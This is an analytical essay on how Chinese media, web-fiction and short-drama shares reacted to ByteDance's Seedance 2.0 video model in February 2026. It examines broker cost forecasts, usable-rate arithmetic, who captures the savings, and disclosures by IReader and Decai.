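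The same analyst's next note, *春晚节点重燃 AI 传媒有望承接 AI 应用新场景* (朱, 2026), reports that the sector's one-month gain had shrunk to 2.4% by 13 February. The sector had gained about 3.5% in the week after the release. If both monthly figures are measured back from the last close, media shares must have risen nearly 10% in about a week in early January. For the sector as a whole, GEO seems to have coincided with a much bigger rally than Seedance 2.0 did.

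### Cinema tickets and official restraint

Advance bookings for the holiday films opened on the same Monday and grew quickly. Deep News' *Eight Films Set for 2026 Chinese New Year Box Office Battle* (2026) reported first-day sales of more than 24 million yuan, including some early screenings. Sales had passed 160 million yuan by Friday, according to Stock News' *2026 Chinese New Year Film Pre-sales Surpass 160 Million Yuan* (2026). By then the film administration and the commerce ministry had launched a programme to promote spending around cinemas in 16 pilot cities.

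Both pieces of news could lift cinema and film shares, and neither has much to do with web novels. Film shares can rise sharply without any help from AI. Bamboo Works reported that Enlight Media's shares more than tripled in nine sessions in early 2025 because of the success of its animated film *Ne Zha 2*, then fell 14.6% in a day. Its 33% gain in the week of 9 February 2026 was much smaller. But the 2025 rise followed huge ticket sales rather than early bookings, so it doesn't show what effect bookings had in February 2026.

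The authorities were trying to slow the market down. On 14 January the three mainland exchanges raised the minimum margin on borrowed share purchases from 80% to 100% (Shanghai Stock Exchange, *Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing Stock Exchanges Raise Minimum Margin Requirement*, 2026). An investor who puts up 100 yuan can now borrow 100 yuan to buy shares, down from 125. RTHK (2026) reported that the change applied to new loans from 19 January and followed record daily turnover of 3.7 trillion yuan and record outstanding margin loans of 2.6 trillion yuan.

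Turnover on 9 February was roughly 40% below the January record. The rally therefore began in a less frantic market than the one that lifted COL in January, which slightly strengthens the case that something new triggered it.

The "national team", a group of state-linked investors that usually buys shares to support the market, was also selling. investingLive (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said the aim was to restrain speculation in AI shares and cited outflows of about $110 billion from exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Although such selling can't explain why media shares rose, it could distort an event study. If the funds mainly held large companies, the selling would have held down the CSI 300 and made smaller media shares look stronger by comparison.

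### Earlier AI releases

Chinese shares had reacted similarly to earlier AI releases. OpenAI unveiled its video model Sora on 15 February 2024. The following Monday, an index of 49 related Chinese companies rose 11.9%, according to Coco Feng's *Chinese entrepreneurs express awe and fear of OpenAI's Sora text-to-video generator* in the South China Morning Post. Several shares rose by the 20% daily limit, including those of the publisher Guomai and the marketing company Insight. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Stocks Jump by Limit After OpenAI Debuts Text-to-Video Model* reported that Insight did not plan to start developing a text-to-video function until the following month.

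The craze that followed ChatGPT was larger. By early February 2023, shares in Haitian Ruisheng, which sells training data, had risen 217% since the start of the year, and shares in Hanwang, which makes text-recognition technology, had risen as much as 129%. Both stocks fell back after state media warned against speculation, according to Kitco's *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023).

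In both cases an American company made the model, and the Chinese companies owned no part of it. These precedents make it more believable that Seedance 2.0 alone could set off a rally. They also suggest that such a rally can happen even when the model has little connection to the companies' earnings.

Academic studies usually find smaller effects, partly because they average over whole groups rather than selecting the shares that rose most. *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (Kodali and Gao, 2024) found a return of 6.66% for 20 leading AI-related companies around the release of GPT-4. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that DeepSeek's release raised the shares of American companies with high exposure to generative AI by 1.2% relative to those with low exposure.

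Li's study of DeepSeek-R1 is the closest precedent for mainland shares, and its results depend heavily on the benchmark. Li first compared the 152 shares with the CSI 300 and then, as a check, with the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies.

| Trading days from the release | Average abnormal return against the CSI 300 | Against the CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day before to 1 day after | −1.8% | −2.1% |
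| 0 to 10 | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 0 to 20 | +3.6% | −4.2% |

Changing the index clearly changed the direction of the results over 20 days, although Li concluded that the direction stayed the same. It also removed most of the apparent gain over ten days, which suggests that smaller Chinese companies in general were rising. The CSI 300 is therefore also a questionable benchmark for the media shares of February 2026, many of which belong to small companies.

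Li's statistical tests also overstate how certain the results are. They count each share once for every day in the window, so 152 companies over 11 days become 1,672 observations. Shares in the same theme rise and fall together, so these observations contain much less information than 1,672 independent ones would. A study of Seedance 2.0 would have the same problem, because a rise in twenty short-drama shares on one morning is closer to one observation than to twenty.

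In an NYU Shanghai thesis, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market*, Chen (2026) examined 104 announcements from 2025 in which mainland companies said they were adopting or developing AI. The average abnormal return from the day of the announcement to five trading days later was 4.4%, but a few large winners had raised it well above the median of 0.5%. After 20 days the average had fallen to 2.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. IReader and COL may likewise have gained much more than the typical media company.

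Studying many releases together reduces the risk that unrelated news explains the result. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 from other developers. It found that American shares that tend to move with AI news did better than other shares around major releases. But it lists DeepSeek-R1 twice, once for its release and once for the day a week later when American investors noticed it. Choosing a date because prices moved on it makes a reaction almost certain. Seedance 2.0 avoids this problem because the first trading session after its release was clearly Monday 9 February.

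### How firmly the cause can be assigned

Nobody seems to have published an event study of Seedance 2.0 by early December 2026. The effect of a single release would be hard to isolate in a week full of other news. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compared DeepSeek's release with that of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around both releases, but company earnings and, in July, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices. Taboga declined to treat the falls even as upper limits on the models' effects, because other news could have pushed prices up.

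Taboga learned more from which companies' shares fell. Shares in the American chipmaker NVIDIA fell 17.0% around DeepSeek's release, when investors thought that AI might need fewer chips. Around Kimi K3's release, shares in two Chinese AI developers fell, Zhipu's by 35.1% and MiniMax's by 17.1%. Those falls look more like fear of a new competitor.

A similar comparison for February 2026 suggests that Seedance 2.0 triggered the rise in fiction, short-drama and AI video shares. These shares were among the market's biggest gainers on both Monday and Tuesday, and cinema bookings are no obvious reason to buy shares in a web-fiction company. It is reasonable to credit the model with most of COL's abnormal gain of 15 to 19 percentage points on Monday, though some buyers were probably hoping to sell at a higher price the next morning.

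The case for Seedance 2.0 as the cause is weaker for film studios such as Enlight, which had both AI video and holiday films in their favour. Holiday films better explain the rise in cinema operators' shares, and Seedance 2.0 can't have caused Hengdian's rise before 9 February unless news of it leaked. The media sector beat the CSI 300 by about 3 percentage points in the week after the release. Even if Seedance 2.0 accounted for all of that, its effect on the average media company's shares was far smaller than the limit-up gains.

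## What brokers expected AI video to do to costs and profits

Investors who bought fiction and short-drama shares that week could find a business case in Chinese brokers' notes to clients. Most of the notes argued that Seedance 2.0 would make video much cheaper, that producers would make more of it, and that companies that owned stories or controlled distribution would earn more. The brokers gave plenty of figures for costs, fewer for demand, and almost none for the profit that would reach a listed company.

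### The forecasts

The most repeated cost estimate appeared on the first day of the rally, in *Seedance2.0 或将加速漫剧行业发展*, a short note for the broker BOC International. 苏 and 周 (2026) wrote that perhaps 90% of the model's 15-second clips were usable, compared with an industry average of about 20%. They expected the cost of a 90-minute video project to fall from more than 10,000 yuan to about 2,000. This would speed up the growth of AI comic dramas. Full animation, the conventional equivalent, can take years to make and cost tens of millions of yuan.

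Guosen Securities published the most detailed case two days later. *Seedance 2.0开启新机遇，从IP到平台、如何看AI漫剧机会* (张, 熊 and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of comic drama, using data from the research firm DataEye and the company 友和文化.

| | Before 2024, without AI | First half of 2025, early AI | Early 2026, AI production line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per minute (yuan) | 2,000–5,000 | 1,000–2,500 | Under 800–1,000 |
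| Cost of a 100-minute drama (yuan) | 200,000–500,000 | 100,000–250,000 | 80,000–120,000 |
| Production time | 3–5 months | 30–45 days | 7–14 days |
| Team | 15–30 people | 5–8 people | 1–3 people |

The last column probably shows the cost that producers had already reached, or were about to reach, with a mix of tools. It can't show the effect of Seedance 2.0, because the model had been in limited testing for less than a week.

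The Guosen team argued that most web novels had never been adapted because film was too expensive, and that cheap video at these costs could "wake" the dormant works. It concluded that investors should value IP owners by estimating the future cash from a steady flow of adaptations, instead of using a multiple of current earnings. That approach is reasonable in principle, but it requires a figure for the profit on each adaptation, which the team didn't provide.

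Analysts at Kaiyuan Securities, including 方, also expected companies with "intellectual property rights and platform traffic" to benefit, according to the IBTimes article *Seedance 2.0*. Huatai Securities favoured IP owners, producers with scarce writing and directing talent, and the leading model makers, according to gmt8press' *Huatai Securities* (2026). CITIC Securities was keener on producers of comic dramas. It considered them customers of the model companies and saw little risk that the models would replace them, according to gmt8press' *CITIC Securities* (2026).

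Huaxin Securities made a much broader claim and gave no cost figures. 朱 (2026), in *Seedance2.0 推动 AIGC 进入卡尔达肖夫指数*, borrowed the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by technological progress, from a remark by Feng Ji of Game Science. In 朱's version, traditional production is a type I civilisation and AI production is type II, so content would move from the age of handicraft to the age of automation. The note suggested shares in film, television, games, animation, publishing, advertising and 3D design. It rated twelve companies as buys, at prices between 18 and 109 times forecast 2026 earnings. One of them, Hengdian, had just told investors that it was not involved in any fashionable theme.

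In a second BOC International note, *Seedance2.0 有望催化 AI 应用反弹*, 王 and 高 (2026) argued that investors' mood was already at a low and that the new model could set off a rebound in AI shares. Their argument hardly depended on profits, so investors could act on it without expecting any film company to earn more.

Brokers had made most of this argument before Seedance 2.0 came out. In May 2025, *AI应用与IP新消费两翼齐飞* (方 and 田, 2025) recommended Shanghai Film and Kuaishou partly because AI would cut the cost of making films. In October, *AI漫剧爆发在即，重视产业链机遇* (张 and 周, 2025) recommended COL, IReader, China Literature and Jetsen, among others, as ways to invest in AI comic dramas. It put the cost of making them with AI at 1,000 to 2,500 yuan a minute. In December, *AI 与 IP相融共生，共驱内容繁荣* (方, 2025) based a strategy for the whole media sector on AI and IP. Investors who followed this research knew the argument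 before 9 February, so the news should have moved prices only as far as Seedance 2.0 exceeded their expectations.

### The cost of a usable second

Because producers also pay for the clips they discard, the average cost of footage worth keeping is:

*cost per usable second* = *price per generated second* ÷ *usable rate*

If 20% of generated clips are usable, a producer needs five attempts on average for each good clip. At 90%, the average is 1.11. If the price of an attempt stays the same, the cost per usable second falls by 78%.

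Wallstreetcn's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* (2026) contains the arithmetic behind the brokers' figure of 2,000 yuan. Ninety minutes of video would cost 1,800 yuan, or about 0.33 yuan a second, if the producer kept all the footage generated. The cost would be 9,000 yuan if the producer kept 20% of the footage, and 2,000 yuan if the producer kept 90%.

But producers soon had to pay much more than 0.33 yuan a second. In March ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, published a price of 46 yuan per million tokens, the units it uses to meter the model's output. A 15-second clip uses 308,880 tokens, according to TechNode (2026), and so costs 14.2 yuan, or about 0.95 yuan a second. Cheng reported in July that this was nearly double what Chinese rivals of the same generation charged (*How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*).

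The table reworks the example with prices rounded to 1 yuan for Seedance 2.0 and 0.50 yuan for its rivals. The last two rows replace the 20% and 90% with ranges for Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, derived from ByteDance's own tests in the Seed team's paper *Seedance 2.0*.

| Case | Yuan per generated second | Usable rate | Yuan per usable second | Yuan for 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February example, older models | 0.33 | 20% | 1.67 | 9,000 |
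| February example, Seedance 2.0 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.37 | 2,000 |
| Older model at half Seedance's price | 0.50 | 20% | 2.50 | 13,500 |
| Seedance 2.0 at the March price | 1.00 | 90% | 1.11 | 6,000 |
| Kling 3.0, ByteDance's tests | 0.50 | 33–59% | 0.85–1.52 | 4,600–8,200 |
| Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's tests | 1.00 | 79–85% | 1.18–1.27 | 6,400–6,800 |

At the higher price, the saving compared with an older model shrinks from 78% to 56%. Compared with Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 costs between 22% less and 49% more per usable second. Producers may still prefer it because its clips look better or match each other more closely, but that is a different benefit from the one in the brokers' example.

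At double a rival's price, Seedance 2.0 saves money only if its share of usable footage is more than double the rival's. Even if 90% of its footage were usable, a half-price model would be cheaper per usable second if more than 45% of its footage were usable.

### Where the 90% came from

According to 苏 and 周, the 90% figure started as an estimate by GeekPark, a Chinese technology site. They wrote that the rate "might" reach that level. On the same day, Wallstreetcn reported a rate of more than 90% and attributed it to media reports quoting several practitioners. By 12 February, *Seedance2.0* (胡, 2026), a commentary from the research arm of China Merchants Bank, stated the figure as fact without a source. All three versions use the 20% baseline and either the 15-second clip or the 90-minute example. They probably all go back to one estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence for the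 figure.

That estimate can't have been based on much production experience, because users got access on the weekend and the first notes with the figure appeared on Monday. Early users also choose what to try and tend to share their successes. Even a clip that looks good by itself may not match the one before it.

ByteDance's later tests suggest that a usable rate of 90% was somewhat optimistic but not absurd, at least by a low standard of usable. The earlier rate of 20% is harder to check. 张 and colleagues wrote that producers using earlier models needed five to ten attempts for a usable clip, which implies a rate of 10% to 20%, but they gave the rate as 20% to 30%. The baseline affects the estimated saving as much as the new rate does. At an unchanged price per attempt, a rise to 90% would cut the cost of a usable clip by 67% if producers had been keeping 30% of their clips, and by 89%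 if they had been keeping 10%.

Other numbers changed as people passed them on. Wallstreetcn quoted a film worker who said that a five-second special effect used to take a month, at an assumed salary of 3,000 yuan, and now took two minutes and cost 3 yuan. In 胡's version, 3 yuan buys two minutes of video, which is 24 times as much for the same price. 胡 also presented the 2,000 yuan for generating 90 minutes of footage as the total cost of producing a short drama, and compared it with more than 100,000 yuan for a conventional production. The saving grew from about 80% to 98% only because the comparison changed.

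### The rest of the budget

Besides generating clips, making a drama involves writing or adapting the script, designing the characters, choosing the shots, fixing the voices and editing the result. If the cost of generation falls by 78%, a producer who spends half the budget on it saves 39% of the total, and one who spends a tenth saves about 8%.

Guosen's figures point to the lower end. Generating the 6,000 seconds of video in a 100-minute drama would cost 15,000 yuan with an older model, at 0.50 yuan a second with 20% of the footage usable, and about 6,700 yuan with Seedance 2.0, at 1 yuan a second with 90% usable. The saving of 8,300 yuan is 7% to 10% of the 80,000 to 120,000 yuan that 张 and colleagues gave for an entire drama in early 2026. Their total also looks much more realistic than 2,000 yuan, since a drama distributor quoted by Cheng in July put the cost of an ordinary 100-minute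 AI drama at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan.

This calculation leaves out the time staff spend writing prompts, looking through failed clips and trying again. Fewer failures reduce that time, which in a team of three could easily be worth more than the saving on generation. Built-in sound and lip movements remove more work. Production costs could therefore fall by well over 10%, but the 78% applies to only one item in the budget.

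The percentage saved is smaller still when promotion is included. Suppose a drama costs 100,000 yuan to produce and its distributor spends another 100,000 on advertising it. A 30% cut in production costs reduces the total by 15%. Many producers pay for advertising to attract viewers, and Seedance 2.0 doesn't lower the price of advertising slots on video apps.

Companies that used to film with actors can save much more. Wang Xiaoshu, the distributor quoted by Cheng, estimated that a live-action drama of the same length cost 500,000 to 1 million yuan, about ten times as much as an AI one. The saving from replacing a camera crew with AI doesn't depend much on whether the usable rate is 70% or 90%. But earlier models had already made part of that saving possible, so it should count as news only to the extent that Seedance 2.0 made AI versions good enough for viewers who would have rejected them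 before.

### From lower costs to higher profits

AI video can justify a higher share price only if it lowers costs, producers make more video, viewers or advertisers pay for the extra output, and the listed company keeps some of the gain. The brokers argued at length for the first two conditions but only briefly for the last two.

Small cost savings can greatly increase profits. If a drama costs 100,000 yuan and brings in 120,000, cutting the cost by 20% doubles the profit from 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, provided revenue holds. If competition then pushes revenue down by a sixth, to 100,000 yuan, profit falls back to 20,000. Whether revenue holds therefore deserves far more attention than the exact usable rate.

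Production could expand. According to Guosen, one to three people can now finish in two weeks work that used to keep a team of 15 or more busy for months. COL had planned to make 300 AI comic dramas in 2025, according to 张 and 周, and its target for 2026 was 1,000 comic dramas.

Demand was also growing quickly. Citing DataEye, 张 and colleagues put the Chinese market for comic dramas at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast 24 billion for 2026, a rise of 43%. Comic dramas made up 5% of all short-drama plays in June 2025 and 35% in December. Their audience also seemed new. Most viewers were men, many aged 24 to 30, while most viewers of ordinary short dramas were over 30 and titles aimed at women had 70% of that market. Comic dramas could therefore add to total viewing rather than just taking viewers from existing shows.

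These figures cover more than AI-generated dramas, which had a monthly share of only 10.88% in December, although their plays had grown 181-fold over the year. Plays of another popular format, crude comedies made from internet memes and still backgrounds, rose 14-fold to 6.12 billion. This suggests that viewers of comic dramas didn't always require better pictures, which casts some doubt on forecasts that better pictures will bring in more money.

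DataEye's own forecasts also imply that each viewer will bring in less revenue. It expected the number of users to rise from about 120 million in 2025 to 280 million in 2026, 苏 and 周 reported. Dividing the market's size by the number of users gives 140 yuan per user in 2025 and 86 yuan in 2026, a fall of 39%. The fall may be healthy, since newer viewers usually spend less than enthusiasts. But it means revenue would grow more slowly than the audience, and it may grow more slowly than production too.

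If the whole industry expanded as fast as COL planned to, output would rise by 233% while revenue rose by 43%, and revenue per drama would fall by 57%. On Guosen's figures, the cost of making a drama fell by between 20% and 60% from early 2025 to early 2026. With reductions of that size, total production spending would rise by between 33% and 167%. Costs would therefore grow faster than revenue unless the reduction was near the top of Guosen's range. The industry may not expand that quickly, and COL was starting from a strong position, but a plan to make three times as many dramas does not by itself imply that profit will triple.

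Feng Ji had made a similar point in the review that investors were quoting as praise. Feng expected the cost of ordinary video to approach the marginal cost of computing (the cost of running the model once more) and warned that content faced "unprecedented inflation", as translated in Stock News' *Seedance 2.0 Ignites Multimodal AI Trend, Enabling Mass Content Production*. Inflation here means that so much video is made that each piece loses value. Prices in a competitive market tend to follow costs down, so if anyone can make a passable drama for the price of the computing, it won't sell for much more than that.

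The best reply to Feng's warning is that viewers don't see a passable story as a substitute for a popular one, and a company that can try fifty ideas for the old price of ten has more chances of finding a hit. Guosen's analysts made this argument, writing that cheap production lowers the cost of trial and error. It works best for a company that can recognise a promising idea early or already has an audience for it. If every competitor also tries fifty ideas, each company's chance of making one of the year's few big hits may not change.

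### Who keeps the savings

Companies that own popular novels are better placed than most to profit from AI video, because a rival with the same AI model can't legally adapt the same stories. The novels also have readers who may watch the adaptations. China Literature already had more than 80 comic dramas with at least 10 million plays each, and more than ten works with over 100 million.

The argument's weakness is that novels in general are not scarce. 张 and colleagues reported that China Literature had opened 100,000 of them to adaptation and IReader more than 10,000. ByteDance had opened over 60,000 from its own fiction app, Tomato Novel. 张 and 周 reported that it subsidized adaptation fees and offered the companies that made the dramas 90% of net revenue. ByteDance can afford to license stories cheaply because it earns money from the viewers. COL and IReader have to compete with those terms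 for all but their best-known titles, so dormant novels might be adapted without earning their owners much.

Producers are in a worse position. CITIC may have been right that the model wouldn't replace them, but other producers using it could. A studio's crew, equipment and capital protected it from competitors when a drama took 30 people several months to make, but they protect it much less against a team of three. 胡 expected one-person crews to become common, doing work that had required dozens of people. That would help individual creators at the expense of listed studios with dozens of people on the payroll. A producer can keep an advantage by using the tools earlier or better than others, or by having writers competitors can't easily hire, so Huatai's condition about scarce talent makes sense.

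Platforms that control what people watch can gain from cheap video even when most dramas lose money. ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the short-drama app Hongguo, which are two of the most important of these platforms. When thousands of new dramas compete for the same viewers, the platform chooses which to show and can change what it pays for them. Cheng reported that by July Hongguo was applying higher multipliers to its payments for realistic AI dramas than to those for ordinary live-action ones, though live action still had a higher base rate. Producers were benefiting from that policy, but ByteDance could reverse it.

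Platforms also receive some of the savings through advertising. When production costs less, competing distributors have more money to spend on attracting viewers, and can bid against each other for the same advertising space. Wang told Cheng's publication that his company's daily spending on promoting AI dramas had risen during 2026 from a few hundred thousand yuan to several million. Hongguo didn't sell this advertising, so the money went to Douyin, Kuaishou and Tencent's WeChat Channels. Kuaishou was one of the few listed companies that could profit from both a video model and the advertising, but its shares trade in Hong Kong and hardly moved that week.

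The model's owner, ByteDance, gets paid before anyone knows whether a drama will succeed. In April, Volcano Engine required customers to commit at least 10 million yuan a year for full access to Seedance 2.0, and COL was among those that paid. Volcano Engine's head, Tan Daize, told Cheng's publication that a customer's benefit from switching must be at least two or three times the cost of switching, so a service that replaces 100 yuan of filming can charge a few yuan. Basing the price on the customer's saving lets ByteDance take a bigger share of that saving whenever it has no close rival. Estimates of the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, were 70% and 90%, but Tan said the true figure was lower than people thought.

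Competition could return some of that margin to producers. *Token成本算盘打响，Seedance开始驶向“五环外* (互联网江湖, 2026) reports that ByteDance released a smaller version in June at 0.5 yuan a second, half the price. By September, TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported price cuts, after a first half in which customers had almost no bargaining power. But lower prices help every producer at once, so competition between producers would tend to pass much of the savings on to viewers and advertising platforms.

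Both BOC International notes also pointed to companies that supply computing power, and 苏 and 周 named the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon. The higher usable rate weakens this argument. If producers used to need five attempts for each clip and now need 1.11, they can make 4.5 times as much finished video from the same amount of generated footage. Demand for computing could still rise, because Seedance 2.0 is a larger model and cheap video attracts new users. An entrepreneur Cheng quoted also thought that cheaper Chinese chips could run video models, which would help Cambricon and Hygon in particular. But investors who assume that waste has nearly disappeared can't also assume that computing demand will rise automatically.

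Of these groups, ByteDance was best placed to benefit because it owned the leading model, two large platforms and a big library of novels, but investors couldn't buy its shares. The listed IP owners came next, mainly for stories that already had a following. Several of them were about to issue statements on how much AI revenue they actually had.

### What the brokers could know

Broker research is good evidence of what professional investors were reading and of the reasons they could give for buying. But the notes of 9 to 12 February can't show that Seedance 2.0 had cut anyone's costs, because brokers wrote them within days of the first tests and took their cost figures mainly from technology media and DataEye.

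The brokers also had reasons to be positive. They earn commission when clients trade, and more people will read a note recommending shares in the week's most popular theme than one advising clients to do nothing. Guosen disclosed that it or its affiliates might own the shares it discussed, trade them, and seek investment banking work from the companies. Huaxin made a similar disclosure. The BOC International analysts declared that they had no financial interest in the companies in their notes. Such disclosures are routine and don't prove that anyone biased a forecast, but they are a reason to give more weight to the brokers' assumptions than to their ratings.

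Some brokers' notes may have influenced share prices as well as explained them. On Monday, 苏 and 周 listed four companies under AI applications, including COL, IReader and the building contractor Decai, without saying why Decai belonged there. IReader and Decai had already risen by the daily limit that day, so the analysts may have chosen them because they were rising, and readers of the note may then have added to the buying.

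Huaxin issued its ratings after much of the rise. 朱 used closing prices from 10 February, by which time Shanghai Film had gained 21% in two days. At 35.78 yuan, the shares traded at 47.7 times the 0.75 yuan a share that 朱 expected the company to earn in 2026. On the same forecast, they had traded at about 39 times earnings before the rally. At that earlier ratio, the new price would require earnings of about 0.91 yuan a share. 朱 rated the shares a buy, which meant they were expected to beat the market by more than 20% within a year, but did not estimate in the note how much Seedance 2.0 would add to the company's earnings.

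## What the companies disclosed during the rally

Exchange rules required some of the companies to disclose how much they had earned from AI video so far. IReader and the building contractor Decai had two of the longest runs of limit-ups. IReader said it expected AI short dramas to make up at most 1% of its 2025 revenue, and Decai said it had earned nothing from them. The filings also list some of the shareholders who sold during the rally, including a ByteDance subsidiary.

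### IReader's three statements

IReader (掌阅科技) made three statements in three days. The first was an abnormal-fluctuation notice dated 11 February, after its shares had risen by the daily limit three times. Without mentioning AI, the company wrote that it had found no media reports likely to have moved its share price and was not involved in any fashionable theme.

IReader disclosed the 1% figure on Thursday evening, after a fourth limit-up, 叶 reported in the Securities Times. In a notice dated 13 February, the company repeated the figure and again denied involvement in any fashionable theme. In the next sentence, it acknowledged that AI short dramas were attracting attention.

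The figure covers only dramas made with AI. According to 叶, short dramas and other businesses derived from IReader's fiction became its largest segment in 2025. Seedance 2.0 might therefore lower the costs of a large existing business or expose it to new competitors. Last year's AI revenue doesn't measure either effect.

On 24 January, before the rally began, IReader forecast a net loss of about 195 million yuan for 2025, or 212 million excluding one-off items, after a profit in 2024. 叶 attributed the loss to heavy spending on expansion in China and abroad.

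IReader's shares rose by the limit again on Friday 13 February, the first session after it disclosed the 1% figure. Investors may reasonably have thought that they could learn little from 2025 revenue about a model released that week. Many may not have cared what the company earned. Daily turnover rose from 5.11% to 15.12% of the company's shares over the ten sessions to Friday, which suggests that many holders were keeping the shares only briefly.

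IReader reported that its shares rose 52.31% over those ten sessions, less than the 61.11% they gained in the last five alone. Friday's close of 37.62 yuan implies a price of about 24.70 yuan at the end of January, so the shares had fallen by about 5% in the week before the rally.

### How much extra profit IReader's rise implied

IReader's shares rose 10.85 yuan, from 23.35 on 6 February to 34.20 on 12 February. The starting price is inferred, but a report by one of IReader's shareholders supports it. The shareholder's lowest and highest sale prices in the week of 9 February were 25.69 and 34.20 yuan, exactly the limit prices for Monday and Thursday if the shares closed at 23.35 the previous Friday.

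The company had about 438.9 million shares, based on a share-sale plan published in January that listed 1% of the company as 4,388,968 shares. Its market value rose by about 4.76 billion yuan in four sessions.

If a business earns the same profit every year indefinitely, its value is the annual profit divided by the return investors require. Rearranging gives:

*extra annual profit* = *increase in market value* × *required return*

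At a required return of 8%, about 381 million yuan of extra profit every year would justify the increase. If profit grows at a steady rate, the calculation uses the required return minus that growth rate. The table shows how much the extra profit needed changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Extra annual profit needed (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Gain to Thursday's close, 8% required return | 381 |
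| As above, but 6% required return | 286 |
| As above, but 10% required return | 476 |
| 8% required return, profit growing 3% a year | 238 in the first year |
| 8% required return, profit starting three years later | 480 |
| Gain to Friday's close, 8% required return | 501 |

These amounts are in addition to the profit investors already expected. On 6 February IReader's market value was about 10.2 billion yuan, which at an 8% return requires profit of roughly 820 million yuan a year. So investors were expecting a large recovery before Seedance 2.0 appeared, and the 2025 loss doesn't by itself show that they were wrong to pay more afterwards.

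If IReader kept 20% of its AI drama revenue as profit, it would need 1.9 billion yuan of revenue to earn an extra 381 million yuan. That margin seems generous in an industry that spends so heavily on advertising. The revenue would equal about 8% of the 24 billion yuan that DataEye forecast for the whole Chinese comic-drama market in 2026, which is a large share but not impossible for an owner of popular fiction.

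However, IReader was starting from very little. If, for illustration, its total revenue in 2025 had been 3 billion yuan, AI dramas would have brought in at most 30 million. That revenue would have to grow more than sixtyfold. Plays of AI dramas grew even faster in 2025, but from almost nothing, and revenue usually grows more slowly than plays.

Licensing novels could also produce profit, with little risk to IReader. Each of the 10,000 or so novels the company had opened for adaptation would have to earn IReader about 38,000 yuan in extra profit a year. If producers adapted 1,000 of them a year, each adaptation would have to earn IReader 381,000 yuan, three to five times Guosen's estimate of the cost of making a 100-minute AI drama. Hardly any producer would pay such a fee for an ordinary novel when ByteDance was subsidising adaptations of its own.

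Savings on existing dramas might contribute more. Assuming the same revenue of 3 billion yuan, IReader would need to save nearly 13% of that revenue and keep all the savings, which competition makes unlikely.

### A small chance of a very large business

Investors can value a share more highly because of a small chance that the company becomes very large, even if the most likely outcome is that little changes. The increase in value is the increase in the probability of success multiplied by what the new business would be worth.

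The next table applies this to the gain of 4.76 billion yuan. The last two columns assume an 8% required return and, as before, a 20% profit margin.

| Value of the new business if it succeeds (billion yuan) | Required increase in the chance of success | Annual profit (billion yuan) | Revenue as a share of the forecast 2026 market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 percentage points | 0.8 | 17% |
| 20 | 24 points | 1.6 | 33% |
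| 50 | 10 points | 4.0 | 83% |

A 48-point increase is hard to believe from one model release, since IReader's competitors got access to the same model. The bottom row needs a much smaller change in probability, but IReader would have to earn most of what DataEye expected the entire market to take in 2026, or the market would have to become several times larger. The market could grow that much if AI dramas replaced much live-action drama or succeeded abroad. In April, IReader's annual report summary, 掌阅科技 (2026), described growth in short dramas as explosive and credited AI. However, it was describing the industry, and the company proposed no dividend for 2025.

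Even in a huge market, it isn't clear why IReader would be the winner. A small chance of great success could justify part of its rise, but that doesn't explain well why IReader gained four times as much that week as China Literature, which had opened ten times as many novels to adaptation.

The full 4.76 billion yuan is also a poor measure of what investors believed. The people trading a share on a given day set its price, and multiplying by 438.9 million shares applies that price to everyone else's holdings. Pessimists who owned no IReader shares had little influence on the price. Someone who bought at 34.20 yuan on Thursday and sold at Friday's close made 10% and needed no view about profits in 2030.

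### Decai's new subsidiary

On 5 December 2025, Decai (德才股份) and a partner from Fuzhou set up Fujian Qixiang Wuxian, a company that media reports linked to comic dramas. Decai held 51% of it through a subsidiary. In a risk warning dated 13 February, Decai reported that the new company had only 3 million yuan in paid-in capital, few employees, and no orders or revenue from comic dramas.

After four limit-ups, Decai's shares traded at 6.07 times net assets, compared with an industry average of 2.61. The total gain of 46.40% implies that the ratio was about 4.15 on 6 February. Decai's market value therefore rose by about 1.9 times its net assets.

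The 3 million yuan could pay for 25 to 37 AI dramas at Guosen's estimate of 80,000 to 120,000 yuan each. One of them might be a hit, but anyone else with 3 million yuan could start the same business, and Decai had no library of novels to give it an advantage. If one to three people can now make a drama, as the brokers argue, a newly founded studio is worth little more than the money its owners put into it.

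Decai had good news in its main business. According to 叶, it expected a profit of 51 to 61 million yuan for 2025 after a loss in 2024, thanks to better margins on building projects and fewer bad debts. That might support a higher share price, but it doesn't explain why the shares rose by the daily limit four times, starting on the first trading day after Seedance 2.0 appeared.

Decai disclosed the subsidiary's lack of orders and revenue in its first notice, dated 11 February, but the shares still rose by the daily limit on Thursday. They began to lag the market on Friday, after the second warning. By 25 February they had lagged it by a total of 20 percentage points over three sessions, which required another abnormal-fluctuation notice. If the index hardly moved over those sessions, the shares were then at most about 19% above their price on 6 February.

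Friday's trading suggests that investors distinguished between the two companies. Both had warned on Thursday evening that AI drama contributed little or nothing to their results, but IReader rose by the limit the next day while Decai lagged. Investors still had a possible reason to buy IReader, which had novels and a large short-drama business, and much less reason to buy Decai. It's hard to know from only two shares whether this explains the difference or whether Decai's buyers had begun to take profits.

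### ByteDance's sale of IReader shares

ByteDance sold IReader shares during the stock's run of limit-ups. Beijing Liangzi Yuedong, wholly owned by ByteDance's Douyin Co., reported selling 4,312,500 shares from 9 to 12 February. The range of sale prices puts the proceeds between 111 million and 147 million yuan, compared with about 101 million at the 6 February price.

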